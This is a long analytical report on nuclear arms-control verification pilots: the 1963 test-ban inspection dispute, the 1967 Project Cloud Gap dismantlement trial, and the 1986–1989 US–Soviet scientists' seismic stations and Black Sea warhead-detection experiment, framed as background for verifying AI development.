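# Staged verification pilots in nuclear arms control and their lessons for verifying AI development

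## What a verification pilot is and why states run them

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. A verification pilot is a trial of a method for doing this, held before anyone relies on the method. Nuclear-armed states, and sometimes scientists acting without their governments, have held such trials since the 1960s, first where little was at stake and later on real weapons and test sites. Since 2025, engineers have begun testing equipment for verifying the use of AI computing, and some people thinking about AI agreements have looked to the nuclear record for guidance.

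The test-ban talks of early 1963 are the clearest example of why states hold trials. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a treaty against all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Seismometers, which record ground motion, could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to a number of suspicious sites each year. It had once insisted on twelve to twenty visits. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, apparently believing that an American ambassador had named two to four as acceptable. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only figure the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten. By February the American figure was seven and the Soviet figure three, and neither side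 would move further.

American officials feared that the Soviet Union could carry out a series of tests undetected. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the number of suspicious events at about 60 a year at a White House meeting on 18 February. He thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections gave a high enough probability of ruling out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed, arguing in a separate paper that the Soviet Union could spread a series of underground tests over several places, learn something of military value and escape detection. American studies had also found ways to hide a test. The US National Academies describe two: setting off the explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was calculated to weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more, and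 timing it so that the signal from a large earthquake would mask it. Soviet delegates dismissed both as efforts to prevent agreement.

Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy. When the American envoy assured him they would not, he compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Llewellyn Thompson had offered a further explanation when he left his post as ambassador in Moscow the previous summer. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative ..."

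The two sides disagreed about procedure as well as the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and leave the details for later. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to settle most of the details first, and told him so in a joint letter in April (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). By then, the American delegate in Geneva had explained what one inspection would involve (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting*, 1963). A team of perhaps 20 to 28 people, 14 of them technical experts from the other nuclear side, would inspect an ellipse of 500 square kilometres around the estimated source, using low-level flights, their own instruments and, if necessary, drilling. The delegate did not estimate how often such a team would find an explosion.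 The number of earthquakes was also in doubt. At the same meeting, the Romanian delegate quoted American senators and officials as saying that Washington had for years relied on seismic records from 1932 to 1936 and had exaggerated the count.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats both figures, three inspections and seven, as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That seems right, although technical estimates also informed the American figure. Suppose that 60 suspicious events in a year include six secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they reach one. Seven inspections would then have a 54 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 28 per cent chance. Real inspectors might do better by choosing the most suspicious events, or worse by failing to recognise a well-hidden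 test. But seismologists could not say what probability would be enough to deter Moscow.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three on-site inspections. Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, suggested that scientists from the three countries meet to narrow their differences, and Hailsham also suggested a research programme. Khrushchev thought the meeting would be a polite exchange of views with no concrete basis. The treaty that the three governments signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. American and Soviet teams did not jointly measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

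### Terms

In this report, the inspecting party is the side that checks, and the host is the side whose site, weapon or equipment it checks. Some checks need no help from the host because they use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote collection. The parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty relied on these alone. On-site inspection puts people or instruments at the host's facility.

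Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host shroud or withhold secret details. The American proposal of March 1963 already contained a version of it. The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from the ellipse being inspected if it explained why in writing. The inspecting party could then continue around the installation or cancel the visit without using up one of its seven. As a last resort, it could treat the exclusion as grounds for leaving the treaty.

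A radiation detector that can confirm the presence of a warhead can also reveal details of its design, so engineers have developed information barriers, which are hardware and procedures that take the secret measurement and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The host wants certification, the assurance that the instrument is safe to use near a weapon and will not leak secrets. The inspecting party wants authentication, the assurance that the instrument works as claimed and that nobody has rigged it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe the two as serving opposite interests, and in practice they conflict over custody of the instrument. If the host has the device alone for a month, its security officers may be satisfied, but the inspecting party then has reason to doubt later readings.

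Verification between rival states also differs from the better-known work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, with James McKeon) describes the agency's task as verification within states and arms control as verification between them. The IAEA applies safeguards to civilian nuclear material. A government declares what it has and where, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity that could go into weapons. Most of the secrets at civilian plants are commercial. In arms control, the host is protecting military secrets from a state that might use them against it, and each party judges the other's compliance for itself. A method that works well under safeguards may therefore fail at a missile base even if it is accurate.

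### Why monitoring can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the problem of 1963 into a bargaining model. One state monitors, and the other may arm in secret. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the monitoring state detects an arming effort that has not yet succeeded. In the simplest case, where the monitoring state uses only its own intelligence, a deal is possible if

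$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda G.$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where $k$ is the cost of arming, $\lambda$ is the chance that arming succeeds in a given period, and $G$ is how much more the cheating state gets with new weapons than if it is caught and punished. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. $S$ is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses $S$ if arming succeeds, because new weapons become visible at once, or if arming fails and the other side notices. The factor $\delta$, below 1, discounts the future. Better detection raises only the left side, so no deal holds if detection is below some minimum $\underline{\tau}$, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

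If national means fall short of the minimum $\underline{\tau}$, the arming state can raise $\tau$ by allowing inspections. But inspectors may also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few working missiles the state has. Above some level $\overline{\tau}$, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. The arming state expects this and refuses inspections that would raise $\tau$ above $\overline{\tau}$, a limit called the security requirement. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only when $\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}$. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, and detection would never have to be perfect.

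Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their model fairly well. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because stocks of war material had run dangerously low and other countries did not know it. Thompson saw much the same motive in Khrushchev. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Panda and McKeon likewise think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each government refuses the inspections that would have satisfied the other's hawks. The 1963 case does not settle the argument. Khrushchev's cat and McCone's hidden test series match the model's predictions, but Kennedy's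 advisers also disagreed about how many inspections were enough.

The severity of the trade-off depends a good deal on what else is near the inspected site or object, and a well-designed procedure can reduce it. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with little to hide. He proposed accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two or three for those regions alone. New technology can ease the trade-off or worsen it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a sensor that makes cheating easier to see may also make spying easier.

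Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the uncertainty that a pilot is meant to reduce. It assumes that both sides know every quantity in it except whether the other is secretly arming. Real governments don't know how likely an untried method is to detect a violation or how much it would reveal, and each has reason to assume the worst. A trial can replace some of these guesses with measurements. It also involves the same trade-off on a small scale, since a host who lets a foreign instrument near a real warhead to test it already risks revealing secrets. States therefore tend to begin with dummies, old equipment or friendly inspectors.

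### Missed violations and false alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state sometimes misses a violation but never accuses an innocent party. They concede in a footnote that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway. False alarms were much of the problem in 1963. If the Soviet Union had kept to a complete ban, all 60 of those suspicious events would have been natural, but each could still have led to an accusation.

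A trial therefore has to measure both missed violations and false accusations, because a detector that always sounds never misses a violation but is useless. Most instruments have a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. For example, a radiation test might pass an object as a warhead if its readings fall within an agreed range. Mayhew and colleagues note that a wide range is easier to satisfy with other radioactive material, while a narrow one may reveal design information. A narrow range will presumably also reject some genuine warheads. To find both error rates, experimenters need to test enough genuine objects and enough fakes. An instrument that makes no mistakes in 20 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

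Governments again have to decide how low the rates must be. Negotiators aim to detect a significant violation with acceptable probability, and each state decides for itself what counts as significant and acceptable. Those judgments change as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues observe that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters far less than hiding 10 per cent of 100, and that once states have eliminated their warheads, even one or two hidden ones could be decisive.

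### From the laboratory to routine use

Trials differ in how much they ask of a method, and it helps to place them on a series of steps.

1. In a laboratory test, developers try the instrument on known samples under conditions that they control.
2. In one state's field trial, a government runs the method at a real site, with its own people playing both host and inspecting party.
3. In a mock inspection among friends, different states take the two roles, often with a dummy weapon. The secrecy rules may be real even though the hostility is not.
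4. In a joint experiment between rivals, as in 1988, each side has cause to distrust the other's instruments and motives.
5. In a trial under draft treaty rules, the parties rehearse the procedures that they expect to be bound by, including time limits and rights of refusal.
6. In routine deployment, the parties use the method as standing practice under an agreement in force, and the results count for judging compliance.

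These steps are ordered for analysis. Few programmes completed all of them, and some took them out of order or stopped partway. Scientists have worked for decades on systems that identify a warhead by its radiation, but Mayhew and colleagues report that no treaty has yet used one. By contrast, the global network that detects nuclear tests runs every day, although the treaty behind it has never entered into force. There is some evidence that starting with modest verification helps. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. However, Baker was comparing systems already in use under treaties, so the finding supports starting with a limited agreement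 more directly than it supports holding trials.

The cases can be compared only if the same five questions are asked of each. The first is what was at stake, since a host may readily show a mock warhead to inspectors whom it would never let near a real one. The second is who built, held and operated the equipment, because authentication and certification both depend on that. The third is whether anyone tried to cheat, because a trial without cheating can measure false alarms but gives almost no information about missed violations. The fourth is what the participants learned about the method, including its failures and its leaks. The fifth is whether any government went on to use the method to judge another's compliance and, if not, whether the instrument or the politics was the reason.

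## The 1967 United States field test of weapon dismantlement

In the summer of 1967, the United States dismantled 40 of its own nuclear weapons while American officers played the part of Soviet inspectors. The trial, Field Test 34, was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began running the project jointly in 1963 to test whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

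The test grew out of an American offer to give up bomb material. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's now declassified final report on the trial, traces the offer to 1960, when the United States proposed moving 30,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet delegates rejected this and later versions, arguing among other things that moving uranium was "not disarmament". In September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, tried to meet that objection by proposing that both countries get the material from weapons they demonstrably destroyed. The United States would give up 60,000 kilograms and the Soviet Union 40,000.

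Dismantling weapons created a difficulty that the uranium offer alone did not have. Inspectors would want to know that the objects entering the dismantling plant were real weapons, and the best evidence is how they are built, which the host wants to hide.

American planners envisioned a cautious procedure in which Soviet inspectors would see the weapons in their outer cases, walk through the empty plant, and then wait outside the fence while the host took the weapons apart. The inspectors would watch the explosives burn, test the recovered uranium and plutonium, and search the plant again. They would never use a radiation detector on a weapon or look inside one. Field Test 34 tried this procedure and several versions that were more intrusive.

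### Sites, fakes and levels of access

Fieldwork lasted from 21 June to 20 October 1967. No single American plant did the whole job, so the organisers used four belonging to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's weapons factories. Workers at Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of the remaining parts.

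The organisers mixed the 40 genuine weapons, all due for retirement, with 32 fakes and presented them in four identical batches, each with ten genuine weapons and eight fakes. The four kinds of fake all contained some nuclear material. The crudest was a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium in its nose. A Geiger counter should have shown that its radiation came from the wrong place. The organisers expected a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays, to expose a mock artillery shell. They thought only an X-ray would expose a modified training bomb, and they expected the fourth fake, built into a training warhead for an anti-aircraft missile, to pass every inspection.

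There were 26 inspectors, all serving officers except one who had retired from the Air Force. They had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training. They worked in teams of two or four, at one of four levels of access to the weapons:

- At A1, they examined the outside of each weapon and recorded its size and weight, with tape over the access doors and markings.
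- At A2, they could also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters.
- At A3, they could also take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers.
- At A4, they could also study X-ray plates of the weapon.

Access to the other stages varied too. Some teams could only watch technicians test the uranium, for example, while others did the work themselves.

### Real weapons, fakes and secrets

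The table combines the agency's results for each level. The last column is its estimate of how many secrets would have been exposed in a plant designed for the purpose.

| Access to weapons | Fakes identified | Genuine weapons called fake | Classified items exposed | Items exposed in a special plant (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: outside only | 3% | 15% | 34 | 1 |
| A2: open doors, Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 | 3 |
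| A3: photographs, radiation instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 | 5 |
| A4: X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 | 59 |

At A1, the level closest to what the planners had in mind for Soviet inspectors, the teams were right 48 per cent of the time. In a batch of ten genuine weapons and eight fakes, they would have done better by calling everything genuine, which would have been right 56 per cent of the time. For the same batch, the percentages work out to about six false accusations for every correct one. The agency concluded that many of the teams' calls were mostly guesses. At A4, the teams made about ten correct accusations for every false one, but they still accepted more than a third of the fakes.

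These rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers built. If inspectors had detected each fake at exactly the access level the organisers expected, they would have caught none at A1, a quarter at A2, half at A3 and three quarters at A4. The actual results were close to this. A different set of fakes could have produced very different percentages, so the steady improvement in detection with greater access is more informative than any single figure. The instructions also affected the rates, because inspectors had to call a weapon genuine unless they could give a reason for doubting it.

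More expert inspectors might not have done much better. After the fieldwork, five teams from the commission's laboratories judged the same objects on paper, using the information available at each level. They identified 8 per cent of the fakes at A1 and 58 per cent at A4. When the agency gave them the information that full access to the dismantling would provide, which no field inspector had, they judged every object correctly. Some teams were still only 99 per cent sure that the genuine weapons would explode with their full yield.

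Of the 34 secret items exposed at A1, the lowest access level, 21 came from walking through the plants and only two from examining the weapons. Tools and fixtures revealed the dimensions of the parts they were made to hold. Inspectors worked out the size of a weapon's pit, its core of nuclear material, from an empty, unclassified shipping container. One team collected a speck of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed another secret. When inspectors examined the weapons themselves, X-rays exposed the most, raising the number of items from six to 58. These totals count some secrets more than once, and the number of distinct items rose less steeply, from 33 at the lowest access level to 60 at the highest.

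The agency therefore recommended a single, specially designed plant with tools that fitted many weapons. The host would mask revealing features on the weapons' surfaces, crush or melt the other parts, and blend the uranium to hide its original enrichment. A3 looks like a reasonable compromise in such a plant, exposing five secrets and catching about half of these particular fakes, though secrets are not equally valuable. When the agency asked anonymous experts to rate what a foreign country would gain from the information at each level, the average scores were about 9 for A1, 18 for A2, 27 for A3, 97 for A4 and 445 for full access to the dismantling. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission were even more cautious. Their memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), written a month after the fieldwork, reported that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive design information,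 particularly about some of the thermonuclear weapons.

If protecting secrets came first, access had to be low and inspectors would have little confidence in what they saw. To be reasonably certain, the inspecting party needed complete access to the whole process. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not claim to have resolved this conflict.

### Cheating in the laboratory

Because the United States had offered a fixed quantity of uranium, a host could also cheat by handing over less than it promised. To test this, technicians rigged the measurements in their own laboratories. At Oak Ridge they remotely adjusted a mass spectrometer, which measures the proportions of different isotopes, so that it overstated the uranium-235 by 2 per cent. At Rocky Flats they swapped a chemical indicator for one of a different strength while the inspectors watched.

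The organisers followed the main test with two more exercises at Oak Ridge, one with selected officers as inspectors and the other with three of the plant's own scientists. Across all three exercises, the technicians cheated on 187 sample operations and the inspectors caught seven, most of them by accident. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of the spectrometer the night before. The three scientists were the best qualified inspectors, but they caught none of the 12 deceptions tried on them.

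The agency's summary describes this detection rate of 4 per cent as "a substantial risk for the evader". Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) similarly calculate in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history of such exercises, that a host who cheated 20 times would have a 56 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the odds stay the same at each attempt, but the technicians corrected their mistakes and got better at cheating as the test went on. Elsewhere in its report, the agency concluded that a host could easily deceive inspectors in a laboratory it controlled, and it recommended that inspectors have their own. Specialists who reviewed the results thought that a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 per cent before skilled analysts would probably notice. On a promised transfer of 60,000 kilograms, that would hide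 a shortfall of nearly 3,000 kilograms.

Weighing everything that went in and came out also offered little protection. The largest discrepancy in a batch was 800 pounds, which was about 3 per cent of the batch's total weight but equal to 93 per cent of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from it.

### Americans on both sides

Only someone who knows all the secrets can count those an inspection reveals, so the commission's classification specialists watched every inspection and recorded each classified item in view. This took about 28 months of staff time. In a real inspection, the host could not have asked Soviet inspectors which secrets they had noticed, and would have been very unlikely to tell them which they had missed. Because all the participants were cleared Americans, the organisers could leave secrets uncovered and show the inspectors X-rays of real weapons. The organisers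 also knew which weapons were fake, so they could measure both missed violations and false accusations.

The counts still do not predict what a Soviet team would have learned. A real host would have tried to hide things associated with the weapons, which the organisers did not do, so a Soviet team might have learned less. But the inspectors picked up only 56 per cent of the classified information exposed to them, which the agency blamed on their limited skill rather than the inspection methods, and they noticed more with practice. Soviet weapon designers with time to prepare might have collected a good deal more.

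The test was even less informative about how well a rival could detect cheating. The inspectors had received a refresher on American weapon design, so they knew roughly what a genuine weapon should look like. Soviet inspectors would have known less. The inspectors were also told to presume that a weapon was genuine, whereas a suspicious rival might have presumed the opposite and made more false accusations. The hosts did not deliberately harass the inspectors, and the agency acknowledged that the laboratory deceptions were simple compared with what a determined state could attempt.

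An exercise among colleagues also cannot show how real distrust would affect an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence can be fragile even between allies.

### What became of the findings

Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission had doubted the test's value from the start, expecting few surprises, and the results did not change their minds. They pointed out that the government had already decided that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses. They thought the only way to be certain that a weapon was real was to set it off, "which we do not regard as either an acceptable or sensible technique."

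The staff had a good point about the transfer, since a kilogram of uranium counts the same whether or not it came from a bomb. But Goldberg had proposed destroying weapons to answer the Soviet complaint that a transfer was not disarmament, and destroying fake weapons would not have answered it. The test also produced at least one useful surprise, which was how much the empty containers and factory tools revealed. The agency recommended that Americans carry out another full trial, with the actual plant, procedures and types of weapon, before the government admitted any foreign inspectors.

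No agreement to destroy weapons in this way followed, and the final report, dated January 1969, was secret. *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* (Aftergood, 2005) describes the test as "scarcely a footnote" in nuclear history and "a road not taken", despite more than a thousand pages of documentation. The method never reached routine use, partly because of politics and partly because the procedure that protected secrets could not identify fake weapons.

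Cliff and colleagues show that later programmes returned to many of the same problems. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on information barriers for checking warhead components. In 2007, Britain and Norway began joint research in which managed access became a main subject, and which later included a mock dismantlement. Neither effort settled how inspectors could be sure that nobody had rigged the equipment. Several studies also revisited the idea of a dedicated plant, although it might be expensive.

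Proving that an object is a real warhead remained especially hard. A 1997 study for the US Department of Energy suggested avoiding part of the problem by tracking a warhead from much earlier, perhaps from the base where it was deployed, so that inspectors would not have to judge an unfamiliar object when it arrived at the factory. More recently, physicists have looked for measurements that could expose a fake without revealing the warhead's design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* compares two such proposals, from 2014 and 2016, with the Cloud Gap findings. One of them would compare neutron measurements without ever recording the secret information, so no barrier would be needed to hide it.

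## American and Soviet scientists test monitoring on their own, 1986–1989

Field Test 34 had Americans on both sides, but the trials of 1986–1989 involved both American and Soviet scientists. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists began recording ground motion near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and three years later American physicists set a radiation detector on the launcher of a nuclear-armed Soviet missile. The Americans worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group. Their partner, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a state institution, so the trials were unofficial only on the American side.

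The partnership grew out of a pause in Soviet testing. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended underground tests in August 1985, but Ronald Reagan was not interested in joining him. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who took part in the scientists' own effort, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). In autumn 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, adding, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Despite his earlier remark, Velikhov spent the weekend seeking his government's approval and then signed an agreement. The Americans needed their own government's permission to export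 the seismometers, and the NRDC chairman's contacts in the Reagan administration helped speed up the approval. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, about six weeks after the agreement.

### Seismic stations near the test sites

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes three stations near Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, towns in the region around the Semipalatinsk test site. The team began with portable seismometers on the surface. By early November it had finished building permanent sites, with some instruments in covered vaults and others in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. Under the plan, the Americans would stay at a headquarters in Karkaralinsk and visit the stations occasionally. Soviet staff would live at the stations, so they would look after the instruments day to day, but data from all three stations would go to the shared headquarters,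 and Soviet scientists in Moscow could also collect it.

The seismologists wanted to record high frequencies because an explosion may stand out there even when an earthquake masks it at lower ones. Von Hippel and colleagues give an example from September 1979, when an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan at nearly the same time. The earthquake dominates the record between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (cycles per second), but the test appears as a tall, narrow spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. American studies in the early 1960s had treated large earthquakes as a possible way to hide a test, but a suitable seismometer could make this method unreliable.

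The Soviet moratorium lasted through 1986, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record and instead recorded natural events and background noise. On 21 July the portable instruments picked up a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away, with a clear signal up to at least 30 hertz, the limit of the equipment's filter. This was new information for Western seismologists. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, earlier regional recordings had come only from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active regions to reach them.

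The boreholes proved worthwhile. *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan* (1988) reports that at two of the stations, in light wind, noise above 20 hertz was about 10 decibels lower in the borehole than at the surface, meaning the buried sensors recorded about a third of the ground motion. At Karasu, where the terrain was exposed, surface noise was 15 to 20 decibels higher than borehole noise, so a network designer could not assume that all three sites were equally good.

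Leith (1987), in *Geology of NRDC Seismic Station Sites in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*, found that all three stations stood on granite remarkably similar to that of Degelen mountain, in the central part of the test site. Seismic waves should behave in much the same way in either direction along a path, so the stations' recordings of explosions elsewhere could also help to show how waves from Degelen would travel outwards. Leith cautioned that other parts of the test site had different geology.

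### How small an explosion could they detect?

In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions underground, of 10, 20 and 10 tonnes. Given, Tarasov and colleagues (1990), in *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*, studied recordings made between 156 and 637 kilometres away. The compressional waves travelling through the crust peaked at 400 times the noise level, and the slower shear waves at 200 times. High frequencies faded sooner with distance, but the shear waves were still twice as strong as the noise at about 50 hertz some 250 kilometres from the source, and at about 14 hertz more than 600 kilometres away.

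The stations easily detected the 10-tonne (0.01-kiloton) charges, which the seismologists put at between magnitude 2.8 and 3.3. This result bears on the other hiding method from the 1960s, setting off a test in a huge cavity, which was supposed to weaken the signal by a factor of 100 or more. If signal strength rises roughly in proportion to yield, a one-kiloton test weakened by a factor of 100 would look much like a 10-tonne charge. Test-ban opponents claimed a factor of 300, which von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated. At that factor, a three-kiloton test would look much like a 10-tonne charge. The nearest station could presumably have detected much smaller charges, given how far the signals rose above the noise.

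A monitoring network must identify what caused a signal as well as detect it. The scientists knew when and where each of the three charges would go off, and nobody tried to disguise one. A real network would also pick up industrial blasts and small earthquakes of similar size, and the three explosions could not show how often it would mistake one of these for a nuclear test.

The team had hoped to open its American stations, at Deep Springs in California and Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada, in the spring of 1987. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, dates them to April 1988, when the scientists also set off three ten-ton charges there. Given and colleagues found that signals above 1 hertz were much weaker relative to the noise than in Kazakhstan, although the noise was about the same. The Nevada rock evidently absorbed more of the waves. American seismologists who generalised from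 their own test site would therefore have underestimated how well stations in Kazakhstan could detect explosions. They might also have overestimated Soviet yields, since the same explosion would produce a stronger signal there. Experts were already disputing the formula that linked seismic magnitude to yield.

### How a detector recognises a warhead

On the flight home from the Nevada demonstration, Cochran and Velikhov decided to work next on detecting nuclear weapons on ships. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become an obstacle in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), the negotiations over long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to limit them because American ones could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. The two governments had agreed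 at their December 1987 summit to hold joint experiments on the problem, but none had taken place.

Scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. One Soviet academician claimed it could do so from kilometres away, and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev wanted to show that this was wrong. He and other Soviet and American physicists calculated the range. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) put it at tens of metres for an ordinary, unshielded warhead.

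Uranium and plutonium emit two kinds of radiation that can escape from a weapon. One kind, neutrons, comes mainly from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons-grade plutonium whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. A kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, while a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium emits fewer than two. A high count on a neutron detector therefore suggests plutonium, though a ship's nuclear reactor also emits neutrons.

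Gamma rays identify the material more precisely because each isotope emits them at its own set of energies. Uranium-235 has a strong line at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and plutonium-239 has one at 414 keV. A germanium detector measures energies to within about 2 keV, which is enough to pick out these lines among many others. Sodium iodide detectors can be much larger, but they blur neighbouring lines together.

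The range depends on how the signal compares with natural background radiation. Suppose that a warhead emits $S$ particles a second and a detector of area $A$ and efficiency $\varepsilon$ counts for a time $t$ at a distance $r$. The background delivers $b$ particles a second to each square metre. The detector will count about $A\varepsilon bt$ background particles, and chance will make that number vary by roughly its square root. For the signal to exceed $m$ of these typical variations,

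$$\frac{A\varepsilon S t}{4\pi r^2} \;\ge\; m\sqrt{A\varepsilon b t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_{\max} = \left(\frac{A\varepsilon t}{b}\right)^{1/4}\sqrt{\frac{S}{4\pi m}}.$$

Counting for 16 times as long therefore only doubles the range. With $m = 5$, chance alone would set off the detector fewer than three times in ten million. The physicists calculated that, at that setting, a transportable detector could find the neutrons from four kilograms of plutonium at up to 40 metres in one minute. Gamma rays from designs with a layer of depleted uranium would be detectable at up to 15 metres. They also included a deliberately difficult design, a uranium core surrounded by tungsten, which no portable detector could find in a minute from more than about 30 centimetres away. They doubted that any warhead in either arsenal was that hard to detect, but thought that someone could probably design one.

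### The cruiser *Slava*

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta, on the Black Sea. The Soviet Navy had removed all but one of the ship's cruise missiles. The remaining missile carried a nuclear warhead and sat in an exposed launcher above the deck. Cochran later learned that Gorbachev had ordered officials to make the warhead available despite strenuous objections from Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapon design laboratory. Soviet officials, reporters, three members of the US Congress and the KGB looked on.

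| Team and instrument | Position and counting time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC: germanium gamma detector | On the launcher, 0.73 m from the warhead's centre, for about 24 minutes | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet Institute of Physics of the Earth: smaller germanium detector | On the launcher | Poorer energy resolution, so added little to the American result |
| Both sides: portable sodium iodide detectors | Short range | Poorer energy resolution, so added little |
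| Soviet Academy: large sodium iodide array | On a vessel passing alongside | Did not detect the warhead |
| Vernadsky Institute: gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore at Yalta | Did not detect the warhead |
| Kurchatov Institute: helium-3 neutron detectors on two helicopters | Flying past at about 30 m and 76 to 80 m, with no more than 10 seconds near the warhead | Located the warhead on both passes |

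The large array failed because it could not distinguish the warhead from radioactivity in the ship's steel. The telescope also failed. Soviet scientists told the Americans that it had located the warhead from about 12 metres a few days earlier, when the *Slava* was in port, but at Yalta the ship was much farther away.

Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the cruiser's length into ten zones and compared the neutron count in each with a threshold. On the 30-metre pass, the count in the zone with the missile was 6.9 a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. On the farther pass it was 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7. Counts in eight of the other nine zones were also above background on that pass, and the average for all nine was 0.9 a second above it, so an underestimated background may explain part of the margin. The closer pass almost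 produced a false alarm. The count in a zone with no warhead was 2.33, against a threshold of 2.32, and the Soviet scientists marked it "maybe".

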